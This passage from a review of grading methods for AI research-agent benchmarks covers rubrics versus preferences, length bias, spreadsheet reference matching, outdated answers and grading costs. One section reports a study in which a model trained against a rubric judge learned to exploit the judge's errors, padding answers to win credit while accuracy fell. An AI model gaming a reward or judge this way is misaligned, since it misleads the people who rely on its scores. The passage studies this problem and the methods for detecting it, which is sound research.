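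Pooling turns a modest tendency to pick the better answer into a fairly dependable result. If 17 lawyers each pick the better answer two times in three, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If each is right only 54% of the time, that figure falls to about 64%. The actual pooled results were similar, averaging 91% for comparisons and 57% for rubrics. With only three levels, the rank correlation also changes in large steps, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

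More lawyers would probably widen the gap. Pooled preferences approach the intended order as long as most lawyers prefer the better report in each pair, but pooled rubric scores approach the order the criteria imply, which may be wrong. The pooled figures are therefore more relevant to a benchmark that collects many judgements. The win rate is more relevant to someone choosing between two reports once, and by that measure a lawyer's preference was wrong a third of the time.

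The quality levels used as the standard are open to question. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method of creating them, and GPT-5.4 chose "excellent" answers over "good" ones in 69 of 100 comparisons. But because GPT-5.4's check was also a comparison, it may have favoured differences that comparisons detect well. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice, the most experienced group, preferred the higher-quality answer only 56% of the time. The group is small, but its result raises the possibility that the levels differed more in appearance than in substance.

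### Was it quality or length?

"Excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. The longer answer was the higher-quality one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a judge who always picked the longer answer would have had an almost perfect win rate. The lawyers' win rate was 66.9%, so they did not always pick the longer answer, but length could still have influenced them.

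To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to reverse the gap in length. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the rewrite would have about 2,600. The "excellent" answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now preferred the supposedly weaker answers more often than not.

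A simple model divides the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a part *Q* that does not:

before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. Length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%).

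This isn't necessarily bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions and deserve to win. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers in other ways. The model implies that "excellent" answers would win only 57% of comparisons if length favoured neither side, which is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. That estimate assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also isn't strictly comparable with the rubric figure, because the lawyers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

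The lawyers also took less time to compare two documents (a median of 1.92 minutes) than to score one with a rubric (4.73 minutes). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer.

Length also makes it hard to interpret their results for LLM judges. All eight models they tested had a higher win rate with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest win rate with comparisons, at 89.0%, against 46.5% with rubrics. Its 89.0% was well above the lawyers' rate, but choosing by word count alone would have produced a higher rate still.

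### Why the rubrics did so badly

The rubrics failed mainly because most of their criteria did not separate the quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the better answer scored higher in 14.1% of comparisons, only slightly more often than it scored lower (10.5%).

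In a sample of 84 rubric criteria, 80% corresponded to one of the six dimensions that the prompt had varied, most often completeness. But two answers that both mention a required point can get the same mark, even if one explains its consequences much better. The total scores were well spread out, so the lawyers weren't giving everything full marks.

Penalties were also a problem for GPT-5.4. Its average positive points rose with quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but so did its average deductions, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the "excellent" answers last. Longer answers presumably offered more places to find fault. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

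Yang and colleagues suggest combining comparisons with rubrics, for instance by having judges consult a rubric before they choose, rather than abandoning rubrics. A developer can learn from a preference which answer won, but a rubric can help explain why, and others can check its individual marks. Different rubrics might have done better, and the results cover only American legal work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, cites a study of US law exams in which an LLM judge that used a rubric to compare answers did as well as one that used it to score each answer. According to the survey, comparison as currently used is better suited to leaderboards than to exams.

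### Applying a rubric all at once or in parts

If a benchmark uses a rubric, its makers must decide whether the judge should apply the whole rubric at once. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, they compared five grading methods on four sets of work that experts had already graded.

In the single-rubric method, the judge receives the full rubric in one call and returns one score. Two other methods split the rubric. The list-of-items method uses a separate call for each required element and adds up the yes-or-no marks, while criteria decomposition has a language model turn the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria. The last two methods rewrite the prompt. Metaprompting has a model write a more detailed rubric, and the other method uses a program called DSPy to tune the instructions on artificial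 examples.

The table gives GPT-4.1's average error, which is the distance between its score and the experts' score as a percentage of the scale. The researchers used decomposition for the essays and harmful requests, and the list of items for the two biology sets.

| Work graded | Single rubric | Split rubric |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 |
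| Answers about biology techniques | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 |

Across the five judge models, the single rubric had a lower error than a split rubric in 17 of 20 comparisons. All three exceptions were smaller models grading the answers about biology techniques, where a question could have as many as 22 required elements. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the split rubric cut the error from 26.3 to 15.5. Smaller models may struggle to apply so many requirements at once. Rewriting the prompt could also increase the error. On the harmful requests, metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error to 43.6 and DSPy raised it to 46.9.

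Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their most prominent result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing a stronger judge model with weaker ones, all using the single rubric. It therefore reflects the choice of model, and the table above is better evidence about the method.

Every method in the experiment used a rubric, so the results don't show that judges do better without one. Even the single score for a biology answer depended on the experts' list of required elements. The split methods also changed other things besides the number of calls, including the wording and the weights, and the new weights came from artificial examples. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers excluded reasoning models.

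Huynh and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on student essays and on the replies to instructions described above, and found that separate calls usually matched human ratings better than a single call covering all the criteria. The difference was largest for the replies to instructions:

| How the judge scored the replies | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
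|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes-or-no questions in separate calls | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The figures are Kendall's tau correlations with human ratings of the same type. When the judges had to answer all the questions together, they answered yes far too often.

The two studies are compatible because they used a single call differently. At RAND, the judge read all the criteria and returned one number. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, the judge had to return a separate verdict on every criterion. The same task made judges less accurate on coding records in RuVerBench. Both studies suggest that one overall score can match human grades at least as well as separate verdicts, and that asking for many verdicts in one response is a bad compromise.

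On the essays, neither form of rubric was consistently better. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437 on one essay question, and most of its separate scores for qualities such as organisation and word choice did slightly better. On another question, its overall scores had a tau of 0.695, and all the separate scores were a little lower. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting the rubric helps when it is complicated but adds needless complexity when it is simple. Adding example essays and context to the separate prompts improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all three essay questions.

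The researchers compared the judge's overall scores with people's overall scores, and its separate scores with people's separate scores. A higher tau therefore means that the judge's scores agree more closely with people's on that kind of rating, but it is only weak evidence of which kind of rating better captures quality.

### Overall grades are easier to imitate

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human graders on nearly 40,000 essays. The graders had given each essay one overall score in one dataset, scores for three qualities in another, and scores for six qualities in the third. Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the graders on all three datasets. Its weighted kappa was 0.60 for overall scores, but 0.41 for the three qualities and 0.32 for the six.

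The essays, writers and scales also differed, so this doesn't show that splitting up the score lowered agreement. The results for individual qualities suggest another explanation. In the dataset with six qualities, kappa was 0.57 for cohesion, almost as high as for the overall scores, but only 0.20 for grammar. The model scored grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, probably because the graders were more forgiving of learners' mistakes when the meaning was clear. Separate scores make it possible to find and correct a disagreement like this, which an overall score can hide. Five essays were usually enough to detect that the model scored grammar too low.

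A more detailed rubric helped only with overall scores. Giving Llama the full descriptions of each score level raised its kappa for overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60. For separate qualities, adding the full descriptions to a prompt that only named the qualities lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39 in one dataset and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the other. Kucia and colleagues think that many long definitions in the same prompt may interfere with each other.

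In the same study, people's overall scores correlated with essay word count at 0.71, and Llama's at 0.47. Better students may well write more, so this doesn't prove bias. But if human graders do over-reward length, a judge could agree with them more closely by making the same mistake.

### Can preferences validate a benchmark's criteria?

Benchmark makers often defend their scores by showing that the scores match people's overall preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, examined how much such agreement can prove, using a benchmark of computer science questions called ScholarQA-CS2. The benchmark's LLM judge scores each report on four measures: how many of the necessary points it covers, how much of it is relevant, whether its citations support its claims, and how many of its claims have full support. The final score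 is their average.

Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three reports at a time, which yielded 600 pairs. How well the benchmark matched their preferences depended on the level of detail:

| Comparison with experts' preferences (Kendall's tau) | All pairs | Pairs on which experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Scores of individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

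With six systems and no ties, a tau of 0.60 means that 12 of the 15 pairs of systems are in the same order and three are reversed. One system, Elicit, caused much of the disagreement, and leaving it out raised the two system-level figures to 0.70 and 1.00. The experts may have disliked Elicit's reports partly because the researchers had reformatted them.

The experts' preferences were an inconsistent standard. Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark's overall score matched an expert's verdict on 51.6%. Ties explain part of the experts' disagreement, since they counted as disagreeing whenever only one of them declared a tie. With half credit for those cases, their agreement was 82.9%. Several systems were also similar in quality, which makes any preference harder to repeat.

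Preferences were even less useful for checking individual measures. The relevance measure matched the experts' preferences on only 34.5% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance if wins, losses and ties were equally common. The judge may have assessed relevance badly, or the experts may have cared more about other things. To separate these explanations, Hwang and colleagues asked experts to assess the same four qualities directly, on questions close to their own fields. Agreement with the judge rose from 25.0% to 58.3% for coverage of the necessary points and from 31.7% to 43.3% for relevance, but did not improve for supporting citations. The judge had therefore measured coverage and relevance better than the preferences suggested, although the sample was only 60 pairs.

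The experts also weighed the qualities differently. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another put more weight on whether citations fully supported the claims. The judge agreed with experts less often when they had greater expertise in the subject. Its overall score matched 65.0% of preferences when experts chose questions near their field, and 57.3% when they wrote questions about their own research. The two groups of questions differed, so expertise may not be the only cause of the drop.

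Hwang and colleagues recommend checking a ranking of systems against overall preferences, and checking each measure against separate human assessments. A benchmark that has passed only the first check may rank systems well but still give untrustworthy scores for individual reports, or untrustworthy explanations of those scores.

### Getting a better total from the same verdicts

A list of criteria can also fail because of how a benchmark adds up the results. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 research reports that six agents wrote on 12 topics. Three experts rated the breadth, depth and overall quality of each report from 1 to 10.

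The benchmark draws its criteria from Wikipedia. It starts with one article and follows links for up to three steps to build a tree of related subjects. Each criterion checks whether a report covers the relationship between two linked subjects, and comes with supporting text from their articles. Each task has about 300 criteria, arranged in ten main branches that represent different directions for research.

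The simplest score is the share of criteria that a report meets. Its average rank correlation with the experts' overall ratings was 0.597. Huang and colleagues then applied a different formula to the same reports and verdicts. Their breadth score gives each main branch equal weight, however many criteria it contains. Their depth score rewards a report for following a chain of related subjects, and reduces the credit for later links if an earlier one is missing. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, and its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.833.

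Weighting branches equally can give very different scores to reports that meet the same number of criteria. Suppose one branch has 40 criteria and nine others have 10 each. One report meets all 40 criteria in the large branch and none elsewhere. Another meets four in every branch. Both meet 40 of the 130 criteria, or 31%, but if each branch counts equally, the first scores 10% and the second 37%.

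The improvement was measured on only 12 topics, with six reports on each. The experts also rated breadth and depth, which the formula was meant to capture, and this may have influenced their overall ratings. But the result shows that a weak correlation between a checklist and expert opinion isn't always caused by bad criteria or a bad judge. In a separate check of 3,695 verdicts, the judge agreed closely with human labels (an average F1 of 0.893), so most of the verdicts used in the simple score were probably correct.

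### What this means for cells with stored values

Neither the DeepWeb-Bench paper nor any of these studies scored figures against stored values and then compared the totals with holistic judgements of the same reports. The closest are RAND's biology questions, which had lists of required elements, and the Wikipedia criteria, which included supporting evidence. In both, the judge checked whether an answer contained specific content but did not measure how far a number was from the correct one.

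The poor performance of the legal rubrics isn't direct evidence that scoring by cell would also perform poorly. Two lawyers can reasonably disagree about which memo is better, but a company's revenue can be checked in its accounts. Even if most readers preferred agent A's report on the battery makers, the backlog it gives for Dorn would still be invented. Ties also mean something different. Two agents that both give the right revenue should get equal marks, but equal marks for two legal answers that both mention a required point may hide a large difference in how well they explain it.

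RAND's advice to use a single call has limited relevance here for the same reason. Splitting a rubric can hurt when the parts need interpretation or their weights are wrong, but a program can compare a hundred figures one at a time without losing accuracy.

The findings about totals are more relevant. A plain average of cells can give a misleading score for a report in the same way as the simple share of criteria in the Wikipedia study. Combining the same marks with a different formula could reverse the order of agents A and B in the battery example. It is unknown whether a different formula would generally bring cell scores closer to expert opinion.

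A direct test would have experts compare whole reports whose figures other graders had already scored cell by cell. Researchers could plant faults of known severity and vary report length separately. They would need several kinds of fault, because planting only wrong figures would favour cell scoring and planting only bad arguments would favour holistic judgement.

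## What a fixed rubric or reference cannot credit

Benchmark makers usually write their reference values and rubrics before grading any answers. Every agent then faces the same rules, but the rules may be wrong or incomplete. A valid answer may differ from the stored one, a report may have a merit that the rubric doesn't list, or the facts may change after the reference values are written. Agents can also learn to satisfy the criteria without producing better work.

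### Correct answers that don't match the reference

A program can compare every cell of a spreadsheet with a stored workbook, but there is often more than one right way to fill a cell. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks, such as completing a financial model or finding the errors in one. Solving a task means changing 594 cells on average. Except in the tasks about charts, a program compares the agent's workbook with one that experts prepared, and the agent passes only if every cell matches. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tries to rule out alternative answers by requiring each task to have a single solution. Two other experts solved each task independently, and tasks were revised if the solutions differed.

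*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, compared this kind of exact matching with LLM judges that used written rubrics. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) each attempted the same 259 tasks, producing 777 workbooks. The comparison program failed a workbook if any cell that the task required the agent to change differed from the reference, or if more than 0.2% of the other cells differed.

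GPT-5.6 Sol then graded each workbook from 0 to 4 under two rubrics. It had written the first, a plain rubric, from only the task and the original workbook. The RubricCraft system wrote the second, using a more detailed prompt and a list of the differences between the original workbook and the reference. A grade of 3.5 or more counted as a pass, and one below 3 as a fail.

| Group of workbooks | Number | Verdict | Program | RubricCraft rubric | Plain rubric |
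|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of requested cells match | 331 | Fail | 42.6% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Only differences are outside the requested cells | 37 | Fail | 100% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Passed by the program | 190 | Fail | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Fewer than 80% of requested cells match | 312 | Pass | 0% | 29.5% | 42.6% |

The figure of 42.6% appears twice by coincidence. The program's two zeros follow from its own rule, so they aren't evidence that it was right.

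The program failed 141 of the 331 nearly complete workbooks. In 37 of these, the only differences were outside the request. The other 104 had at least one mismatch in a requested cell, so failing them was correct under a rule that requires every cell to match. The same program could give partial credit by reporting the share of cells that match.

Exact matching can penalise a good edit, as it did in one workbook. The task was to audit a model of a leveraged buyout (the purchase of a company mainly with borrowed money), using formulas instead of typed-in values where appropriate. The agent replaced a rate of 0.053 with a link to the debt schedule, where 0.018 + 0.035 gives the same number. The program compares formulas in this task, so it counted the link as a mismatch. The RubricCraft rubric explicitly accepted equivalent links, and the judge gave full marks.

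That link alone did not fail the workbook. All 21 requested cells were right, but 46 of the other 4,436 cells differed from the reference, counting the link, and the rule allows only eight differences. Some of the remaining 45 could be real damage.

The rubrics were more flexible but also passed more bad work. Under the RubricCraft rubric, the judge passed 92 (29.5%) of the 312 workbooks that had fewer than 80% of the requested cells right. Requiring a perfect 4 would cut this to 9.0%, but it would also give up most of the flexibility, because only 63.4% of the nearly complete workbooks would pass, not many more than the 57.4% that the program passes.

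### When the reference itself is wrong

Some of the workbooks marked wrong may have been right, because the reference workbooks contain errors. RubricCraft revealed these errors when it used several attempts at a task to check its rubric for faults. A criterion may be unfair if good attempts fail it, and the rubric may have a gap if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion mentions. The system then rewrites the rubric and regrades attempts with it.

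For the results in the table, it had examined only one attempt at a time, and these repairs made no measurable difference compared with the unrepaired first drafts. The advantage over the plain rubric therefore came from the prompt and the information about the reference.

The system had accepted the first-draft rubrics for 20 tasks after seeing one attempt, but changed them after examining attempts from all three models. AI agents then audited 19 of these changes against the cells where the models and the reference disagreed. They judged that 11 changes improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. They also found the reference wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, even though the experts had produced independent solutions.

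The 19 tasks aren't a random sample, so this doesn't mean that most references are wrong. If the auditors were right, at least 11 of the 259 tasks, about 4%, have a faulty reference. But the auditors were AI agents too, and could make the same mistakes as the other models. A repair could also make a rubric worse, for example by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Disagreement with several models is therefore a good reason to check a reference, but not enough reason to replace it.

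The repairs also made grading more lenient. On the affected tasks, the judge passed 61% of the Astra workbooks counted as wrong under the repaired rubrics, compared with 11% under the first drafts. Some of these passes were right because the reference was bad, and others were errors. The comparison covers only 19 workbooks, and RubricCraft had used the same workbooks to revise the rubrics.

Other errors came from the workbook files rather than the rubric. A spreadsheet file usually contains both formulas and their latest results, but these workbooks had no results saved, so the judge had to work out the formulas itself and sometimes relied on old values from the original file. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore had Excel recalculate the workbooks before the main grading.

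To measure the effect, they graded Astra's workbooks for 242 tasks three times in each form. With the RubricCraft rubrics, 43% to 52% of wrong workbooks passed before recalculation, depending on the run, and an average of 32.1% passed after it. The share of workbooks whose verdict changed between runs fell from 16.5% to 9.1%. In one bond task, a model had treated the whole final payment of $15,900 as interest, which produced a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. The judge gave the workbook 4 when it could see only the formulas, and 2.7 after recalculation.

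### Merits that nobody listed

A rubric can also be correct but incomplete. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a column of totals. One agent writes formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers. If the rubric checks only that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged, both agents get the same score, even though only the formulas will update when the user edits the data.

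The battery comparison has the same problem. Suppose agent E gets all twelve cells right and also discovers that most of Birch's backlog comes from one customer that is close to bankruptcy. This finding could decide the investment, but E earns no credit for it because no cell covers it.

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that no list of criteria can cover everything that matters in complex, open-ended work. Published lists for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50, and even those were not exhaustive. Some works will have important features that a short list omits, and some qualities are hard to put into words.

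Criteria also interact. A confident recommendation is good if the evidence is strong and bad if the evidence is weak, but simply adding up the scores counts confidence and evidence separately. Even six criteria form 15 pairs that might interact this way.

When a grader notices an important quality that isn't among the published criteria, ignoring it gives a misleading grade, but counting it breaks the promise to use only those criteria. According to Sadler, teachers commonly adjust the marks for the listed criteria until the total matches their overall impression, so the separate marks no longer explain the grade.

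Sadler proposes that a list of criteria is adequate only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that does poorly on some of them, or a mediocre work that does well on all of them.

His evidence comes from conversations with academics, not an experiment. He also excludes tasks where measurable criteria fully define quality. Filling in the cell for Alder's revenue is close to such a task, so his argument applies much more to the recommendation than to the twelve figures.

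Even people who want to write down their criteria may not know them before they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners using a tool to set up automatic checks of a language model's output. Most worked on a supplied task, extracting names from 100 tweets with the model. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

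Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet said "#Nike".

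Criteria drift isn't always an improvement. Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault makes the standard more complete, but relaxing "all" to "most" may just mean that the grader has grown used to the model's mistakes. The study was small, and people who know a task well may have more settled criteria, but it suggests that benchmark makers should grade a varied set of answers before they fix a rubric. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

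The main argument for fixed criteria is that unstated standards are hard to apply equally. If a judge gives agent E extra credit for discovering the troubled customer, it should look for equally valuable discoveries in every other report, including those it has already graded, which is hard to do when it scores reports one at a time. A written criterion makes the extra credit visible and lets someone else apply the same standard to the other reports.

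Sadler accepts that traditional holistic grading has serious problems. An average essay can get a lower mark because it follows several strong ones, and a teacher's standards can shift during a long session. He therefore says that the weaknesses of preset criteria are not enough to justify holistic grading. He suggests that students learn to recognise quality by judging many pieces of work instead of relying on lists of criteria. Examples could also help an LLM judge, but two judges may still draw different lessons from them.

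### Facts that change

A reference value can also be right when the benchmark comes out and wrong a year later. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five factual benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers can change and used an automated search to find the current answers. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the stored answers to these questions, depending on the benchmark, no longer matched the current ones. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China instead of India as the most populous country.

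Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but would lose the mark because the reference was outdated. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this happened on 8% to 24% of the questions they had selected. GPT-4o-mini had some of the highest rates, at 17% to 24%. In a manual check, the search results were right about 90% of the time, so some of the apparent changes are search errors. None of the eight models was a research agent. An agent with web access would probably find the current answer more often and lose more marks as a result.

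Outdated references can also give a model credit for repeating old information when a question asks about the present. One of the benchmarks, BoolQ, can supply a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the stored answers. With the passages, it matched the stored answers 12.2 points more often.

### Learning to satisfy the rubric

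Developers use rubrics to train models as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on medical and scientific questions, then used three stronger models to check the training judge's verdicts.

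When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, the model learned to exploit its mistakes. At regular intervals, the researchers had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these new credits early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

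A better judge couldn't correct faults in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. These models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A model could therefore gain marks by adding material, even if the answer became longer and less accurate. These answers are close to the case in Sadler's test where work meets the criteria but isn't good.

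The preferences came from language models, not people, and each training set-up ran only once. The link with the rubrics' weights is also only a correlation. Researchers could test whether it is causal by training the same model again with more weight on correctness and brevity.

Holistic scores can be gamed too. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier research that trained models to score well with a second model, which was trained to predict human preferences. Beyond a certain point, more training lowered the quality of the answers, as measured by a better model.

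A precise reference value is harder to game, because adding text to a report doesn't correct a wrong revenue figure. But agents can still exploit a lenient scoring rule, such as the one in DeepWeb-Bench that gives full credit for very wide ranges.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for gaming by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps. A growing gap suggests gaming, while a constant one may mean only that one judge is stricter. The method also leaves out some criteria at random during training, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty criteria before training. Neither method can give credit for a quality that no criterion mentions.

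### Making the rules more flexible

The simplest remedy is to store several accepted answers for a cell and give the agent the best score it earns against any of them. This works for alternatives that somebody has already thought of, such as a different link that gives the same number. Adding an accepted answer can raise scores but never lower them, so an agent graded before the change may look worse than a later one that gave the same answer, unless someone rescores the earlier results.

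Benchmark makers can also write an exception for a single cell, as Xie and colleagues do in DeepWeb-Bench. If Alder publishes one revenue figure that includes a joint venture and another that excludes it, an exception could accept either figure if the agent says which it used. The exception could change an agent's score by up to 8.3 points in the twelve-cell table, but by at most 0.016 points in a benchmark of 6,400 equally weighted cells.

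Comparisons stay fair if the exception applies to every agent, including those graded earlier. But people who add exceptions after seeing the answers are more likely to notice the alternatives chosen by the agents they study most closely.

With a fixed cutoff date, a benchmark can include questions about changing facts without its references going out of date. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate cutoff date for each of its 400 questions about companies and markets. The agent can't use the live web, and its search tool returns only articles published by the question's cutoff date. The researchers void any run in which they detect that later information has leaked in. They also keep the rubrics private, which makes them harder to game.

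The rubrics have separate criteria for facts that the agent could have found before the cutoff, such as a company's latest earnings, and for whether its analysis anticipated later events, such as a fall in demand. A report can therefore get credit for sound research even if its forecast turns out wrong.

The facts before a cutoff date don't change, so old and new scores can remain comparable for years. But a model released after the cutoff may have learned about later events during training, and filtering the search results can't remove that knowledge. This could give newer models an unfair advantage on the forecasting criteria. The benchmark also tests how well an agent searches a fixed collection, not how well it finds current information on the web.

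Stating a date in the question is less restrictive, but an agent on the live web may still report later figures, as DeepSeek-V4 Pro did in the LifeSearch task about software popularity. *ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about business data, instead keeps a dated record of the correct answers. Its program can check an answer against what was true when the agent retrieved the data, and so distinguish outdated information from faulty reasoning. This is possible because the benchmark generates the data itself, whereas nobody has such a complete record of the web.

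*DR-Arena* (2026) avoids old references by generating new tasks and answers from the live web. Agents tested at different times therefore face different questions, and comparing them fairly would require retesting the earlier agents.

Benchmark makers can also correct their rules and publish each revision under a version number. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that this may be necessary even when experts supply the reference labels. They asked specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims at first, and on 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing challenges from AI agents. The benchmark logs changes and ties every result to a specific version.

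Correcting a few references can change a ranking. In the original *SpreadsheetBench 2* results, GPT-5.2 scored 26.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.7%, a difference of ten tasks. If the auditors were right about the 11 faulty references, and Gemini had solved all 11 tasks while GPT-5.2 had solved none, correcting the references would reverse the order. That is an extreme case, but earlier answers need regrading after a reference is revised, just as they do after the judge changes.

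Testing a revised rubric on attempts by several models, as RubricCraft did, can reveal valid alternatives that the rubric's writers missed. But if those models are also evaluated on the benchmark, the revised rubric may favour their methods or accept their shared mistakes. It would be safer to use some models' attempts to find problems, check each correction against independent evidence, and then test the revised rubric on attempts by other models.

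## What each method costs

Writing a rubric or a set of reference values takes expert time before scoring begins. An expert who gives overall verdicts needs little preparation but has to read every new report. Which method takes less expert time therefore depends on how many reports there are to score.

For one task, the cost of scoring *n* reports with a rubric or stored references is roughly

cost = W + Ut + n(j + c)

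where W is the cost of writing, U is the yearly cost of upkeep as facts change, t is the number of years, j is the LLM judge's cost per report, and c is the average cost per report of having people check the judge. If an expert judges every report instead, at a cost of e each, the total is *n* × e. The two totals are equal when

n = (W + Ut) / (e − j − c)

If j + c is more than e, the rubric never pays for itself.

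### Writing the references and rubric

Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours of human work on ResearchRubrics, or about 28 hours for each of its 101 tasks and 65 minutes for each of its 2,593 criteria. One expert proposed a prompt and its criteria, a second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and a third independently did a final review. The total appears to include writing the prompts, which a benchmark with holistic scoring would also need, so the rubrics alone took somewhat less time.

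*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure for reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, including writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three models' answers against them. These hours exclude the time of reviewers, who found that 41% of the criteria needed improvement.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), one of the more labor-intensive methods, tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, two engineers drafted a rubric and one of the paper's original authors checked it, which took many tens of hours. The rubrics average 416 criteria.

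Compiling the 6,400 reference values in DeepWeb-Bench took less work than 6,400 separate pieces of research would have. The average cell cites 3.2 web addresses, but a whole task of 64 cells cites only 22 different ones, because one annual report can supply figures for many cells. Xie and colleagues also audit each task before admitting it, checking, for example, that every source is still reachable or archived and that the units, dates and arithmetic are consistent. They correct any task that fails and audit it again.

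If we assume that each record took 15 minutes, the whole set would take 1,600 hours, or 16 hours per task. The nine models' answers produced 55,936 cell judgements, so each reference value was used about 8.7 times. That would be 1.7 minutes of labour per judgement, and each new agent tested would lower this figure.

### Running the judge

Starace and colleagues compared the cost of several judges, using prices from March 2025. For the human judge, they assumed 12 hours of work at $100 an hour.

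| Judge | Cost per submission | Agreement with human graders (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| Human expert | $1,200 | used as the standard |

More expensive models weren't reliably better judges. The most expensive model cost more than 12 times as much as o3-mini and agreed with people only slightly more often. Random marking would score 0.49, so the cheapest judge was not much better than chance.

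Even $66 is a lot for one automatic grading. The judge makes a separate call for each criterion, and each call includes the paper, part of the rubric and the relevant files from the submission. This adds up to about 50 million input tokens per submission, or 120,000 per criterion. Running the agent can cost far more than grading its work. A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400, so grading made up a seventh of the total.

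The judge in ProfBench needs much less input, about 1,700 tokens per call, because it is given only the answer and one criterion. Marking half of the benchmark's 7,347 answer-criterion pairs cost $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.70 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The two judges tied on a measure that rewards agreement with people and penalises favouring particular models. The tie may overstate how good the cheaper judge is, because Wang and colleagues chose its settings for each type of criterion after seeing its results on the same data.

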